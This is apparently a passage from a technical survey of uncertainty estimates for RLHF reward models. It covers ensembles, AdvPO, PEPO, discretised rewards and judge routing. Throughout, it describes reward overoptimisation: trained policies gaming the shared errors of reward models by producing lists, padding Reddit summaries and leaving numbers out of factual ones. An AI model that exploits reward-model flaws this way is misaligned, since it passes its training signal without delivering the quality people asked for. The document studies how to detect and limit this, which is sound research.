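| Response A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Response B | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.56 | 0.4 | 1.44 |

Doubling the uncertainty estimates quadruples the penalties, so B overtakes A. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r̃/τ). A's factor is about 1.5 times B's with the original estimates but only 0.4 times B's with the doubled ones. The area under the ROC curve would be the same for both sets of estimates.

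### The gold-reward experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a version of the gold-reward experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on these labels. The five models differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some runs, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

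For best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher with the noisy labels. With those labels, using the mean still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the variance rule did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (τ = 0.01) stopped it with no noticeable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed τ = 0.2, which limited the policy so much that the final score was considerably lower. Ensembles of four reward models worked better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model added little.

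With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores for the policy's responses grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean but only about 20% under the variance rule. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from responses that divided the ensemble, but not from those that every member overrated. The gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so any errors in its scores counted as true quality.

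### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared five-member ensembles whose members came from separately pretrained language models with five-member ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. Different pretraining had a large effect, with two reward models from different pretraining runs choosing different responses from the same 16 more than half the time.

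In a test on summarising Reddit posts, 3-billion-parameter reward models selected summaries by best-of-n sampling, and a larger reward model compared these summaries with the starting model's. Summaries selected by single reward models won 85.3% of the comparisons on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining. The rule for combining rewards made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

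In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell as the training reward rose, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of separately pretrained models. Overoptimisation appeared greater when measured with a language model that was not trained on the preference data than with the larger reward model. This is probably because the larger reward model had learned from the same data as the reward models used in training, and so shared some of their errors.

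Even separate pretraining left several faults untouched:

- About 8% of the responses in the chatbot preference data were lists, whether labellers preferred or rejected them. After training, about half of the policy's responses were.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes easier to avoid.

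All the reward models in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so the spread of their scores gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the reward models' training data. Policy training can reach regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers warn that dropout may fail in the same way, and recommend methods whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

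Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each member overrates lists by 2 points and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 on every response. Averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but lists are still overrated by 2 points. The members' scores have a spread of about 1 for both lists and other responses, so any penalty based on that spread lowers both by about the same amount.

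*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the optimal policy for the members' average reward. If the members are unbiased, this is also the optimal policy for the true reward, but adding members does not remove the effect of a bias they share.

### Cheaper ensembles and later penalties

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saved memory in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* by training one backbone with three linear heads and taking the minimum of their rewards. With reward models and policies of 1.3 billion parameters, the gold score during PPO was similar to that obtained with three complete reward models, while with a single reward model it rose and then fell, as usual. The similarity is probably due as much to the limits of the complete models as to the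 strengths of the heads. If all three complete models came from the same pretrained model, they already shared many errors, so sharing a backbone removed less diversity.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues object to penalising each response separately, because this assumes the worst about all of them at once. Suppose a reward head's weight for a feature lies between −1 and 1, and the feature is 1 in response A and −1 in response B. Separate penalties reduce both rewards to −1. But no single weight gives both responses that reward, and a policy that writes them equally often has an average reward of zero whatever the weight is. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single set of plausible weights that gives the policy the lowest reward relative to reference responses to the same prompts. This comparison also cancels features that depend only on the prompt. The researchers prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic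 than separate penalties, and report better policies in human-assisted evaluations on dialogue and summarisation. AdvPO still relies on the embedding, so it can't detect errors in the embedding itself.

A similar idea can protect DPO, which has no separate reward model, against over-optimization. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference data into parts and trained a LoRA adapter on each. Their method, PEPO, gives a response a high probability only if every adapter does. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the responses a good policy would write, whereas the guarantee for ordinary DPO requires the data to cover everything any policy might write. The proof applies only to finite tables of prompts and responses.

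In experiments with language models, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and stabilised. At its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model. The better of two rival methods designed to counter overoptimisation won 70.7% and 82.8%. Two or three adapters were enough, and for two of the models, more adapters worsened the results because each had less data to train on. Splitting the data makes the adapters differ more, but they still start from the same pretrained model.

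Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, used uncertainty to ignore small reward differences rather than to lower rewards. They were concerned that a policy can learn to exploit meaningless differences between equally good answers. For example, when a prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one reward model gave −1.3 to the answer Novak Djokovic and −8.2 to Hsieh Su-wei, although both are correct. The method runs the reward model four times with dropout and calculates the probability that two rewards differ by less than a tolerance Δ. It treats responses as equal if this probability is high enough for every pair in their group.

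They trained policies with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The grouped rewards did better than the original rewards by more than one standard deviation in ten of 24 comparisons and showed no clear loss in the others. They made training about 15% slower. Some of the gains came from reducing the harm that training did to the model. With one reward model, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 47.2% before training to 39.5% with the original rewards and 45.9% with the grouped ones.

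Uncertainty may not account for much of this success. For the reward model in the Wimbledon example, the method treats two responses as equal only if there is at least an 80% chance that their rewards differ by less than 10. If the rewards for Djokovic and Hsieh each had a dropout standard deviation of 2, this probability would be 0.86, and the method could group them. With a standard deviation of 4, it would be 0.71, and they would stay apart. When the rewards differ by more than the tolerance, the probability is always below 0.5, so at these settings greater uncertainty can keep two responses apart but never make them count as equal. A fixed tolerance without dropout might work just as well, but none of the main baselines uses one. If it did work as well, that would also explain why taking more dropout samples did not improve the results.

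*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (UARM) proposes giving uncertain rewards less weight in reinforcement learning, but it mainly reports offline tests of reward prediction and leaves broader tests of training to future work.

### Asking a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues used the uncertainty of their pairwise reward model to decide when to call DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before judging. They sent pairs with uncertainty above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1 and used the reward model for the rest. As a control, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The times in the table are for the whole benchmark.

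| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |
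| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending the judge about a quarter of the pairs gave two thirds of the improvement from sending them all. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing methods by number of calls slightly overstates the advantage of uncertainty routing. With about 540 seconds of judge time, uncertainty routing reached 90.6% and random routing 89.1%, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 points when the number of calls was equal.

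Combining a reward model with a judge can be more accurate than using either alone. On RewardBench's chat category, the reward model was right on 95.8% of pairs and the judge on 95.5%, but sending the reward model's uncertain pairs to the judge at the lowest threshold raised accuracy to 98.3%. The two must have made different mistakes, and the uncertainty estimate identified some of the reward model's mistakes.

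Random routing is a weak baseline. Routing the pairs with the smallest margins to the judge would require no uncertainty estimate, but Xu and colleagues do not report results for it. They argue that a small margin often reflects real disagreement between people, which a better judge can't resolve. That is plausible, but on benchmarks with checkable answers, a small margin could still be a good sign of error.

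They then used the system to train a policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, and the reward model or the judge compared every pair. Each response's training signal was its average margin over the other three. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instruction following, the starting model's win rate was 24.5%. Training without the judge raised it to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge gave 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for a similar number of random pairs.

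These differences are small, and Xu and colleagues give no error bars for them. When they sent a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than with no judge. More accurate comparisons should not normally harm a policy, so this drop suggests that chance variation is at least as large as the effect of routing. The evidence that uncertainty helps choose which pairs to check is therefore much stronger than the evidence that choosing them this way improves the policy.

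### What each use needs from the estimates

Routing with a fixed budget only requires the uncertainty estimates to rank pairs in the right order, as does labelling the most uncertain pairs. Routing with a fixed threshold also requires the scale of the estimates to stay stable. Xu and colleagues' threshold of 1.35 sent 24.1% of pairs to the judge on RewardBench but only 6.6% during policy training, so a developer who set the threshold on the benchmark would have greatly overestimated the number of judge calls in training.

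The best order for routing pairs to the judge depends on how much better the judge would do than the reward model, which is not exactly the same as how likely the reward model is to be wrong. On RM-Bench, the judge was right on 95.7% of mathematics pairs and the reward model on 59.5%, but on safety pairs they were almost equal, at 92.0% and 91.2%. Calling the judge on an uncertain safety pair therefore usually brings little benefit.

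Penalties need the right scale relative to both the rewards and τ. For example, UARM's error in converting interval widths would not harm routing with a fixed budget, but it would make a variance penalty four times too large.

An ensemble can resist overoptimisation only if its members make different errors on the responses the policy learns to write. Uncertainty estimates with good order and scale on a fixed dataset do not guarantee this. The estimates could be high for most of the ensemble's mistakes on ordinary chatbot responses, few of which are lists, while its members all overrate the lists that fill the policy's output after training.

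### Should estimates be judged apart from training?

*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates without training any policies. It argues that PPO and DPO introduce confounding variables, and that finding good estimates in isolation gives researchers a more reliable foundation than resource-intensive experiments with the whole training process. The opposing view is that uncertainty estimates are tools and should be judged only by the policies they help produce.

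Other factors can confound training results. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.2 stopped a single reward model's overoptimisation without any uncertainty estimate. A few unlucky runs can also distort an average. In one of Viswanathan and colleagues' settings, a single failed run pulled average accuracy with the grouped rewards down to 33.4%, compared with 51.6% with the original rewards. Confounding is a reason for better controls, but it does not justify leaving training out. Researchers can fix the rewards, the starting policy and τ, vary only the uncertainty estimate, and repeat each run with several seeds.

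Such experiments take a lot of compute, as *RewardUQ* argues. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours just to generate and score the responses for best-of-n sampling, without any policy training. Testing reward models in isolation lets researchers compare many more methods and backbones with the same compute.

An isolated test may not measure only the quality of the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ*'s ranking score also depends on the win rate and β, and its methods differ in how they train the reward model. A fixed set of responses can also hide important differences between reward models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' work, equally accurate models disagreed much more about the responses that optimisation selected.

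The argument also assumes that a good isolated score predicts usefulness, and there is little evidence for this. No study seems to have ranked several uncertainty methods by an isolated score and then checked whether the ranking matched the quality of the resulting policies. Thies and colleagues found a correlation between calibration and accuracy, but both are isolated measures.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closer, with a judge trained to give accurate probabilities that an answer is correct. During reinforcement learning, its expected calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge with the same backbone. The judge therefore stayed well calibrated as the policy's answers changed. However, the better reward "only partly becomes a better policy", because for some groups of answers neither judge gave the policy a usable signal.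 Group-based training may be part of the reason, since it uses differences between rewards within a group, often divided by the rewards' standard deviation. If better calibration only rescales the rewards, this division removes the improvement.

Viswanathan and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether their isolated score predicts how reward grouping affects policies. The score averages how well a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones and how well it gives equally good answers nearly equal rewards. The table compares the change in this score with the change in policies' accuracy on MATH, both in percentage points.

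| Reward model | Change in isolated score | MATH, τ = 0.01 | MATH, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | +1.5 | −2.3 | −18.2 |
| Skywork V1 | +4.1 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| ArmoRM | +6.3 | +18.9 | +24.3 |
| GRM | +11.4 | +6.4 | +0.5 |

The rank correlation is 0.8 at the lower τ and 0.4 at the higher one. With only four reward models, a correlation of 0.8 or more would arise by chance one time in six. The test also evaluates the processed rewards, not the uncertainty estimates behind them. The result is encouraging, but the test is far too small to support the premise.

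A bad uncertainty estimate can improve results by accident, which is a problem for the view that only results in use count. Suppose an "uncertainty" estimate merely grows with the length of a response. Penalising it would improve the Reddit summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, where the policy exploited the reward model by writing too much, but would worsen the factual summaries, where the policy wrote too little. A researcher who saw only the first result would recommend the method. An isolated test that compared the estimates with actual errors could show that the improvement was accidental.

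How well *RewardUQ*'s argument holds therefore depends on how the uncertainty estimates are used. For routing pairs from a fixed pool, the isolated test is almost the same as the task, so a good score for ordering mistakes is strong evidence that the estimates will work. For penalties, an isolated test can reject estimates of the wrong size, but the effect of an estimate of a given size still depends on τ and the optimiser. For resisting overoptimisation, the argument fails unless the test includes responses from a policy that has already optimised against the reward model.
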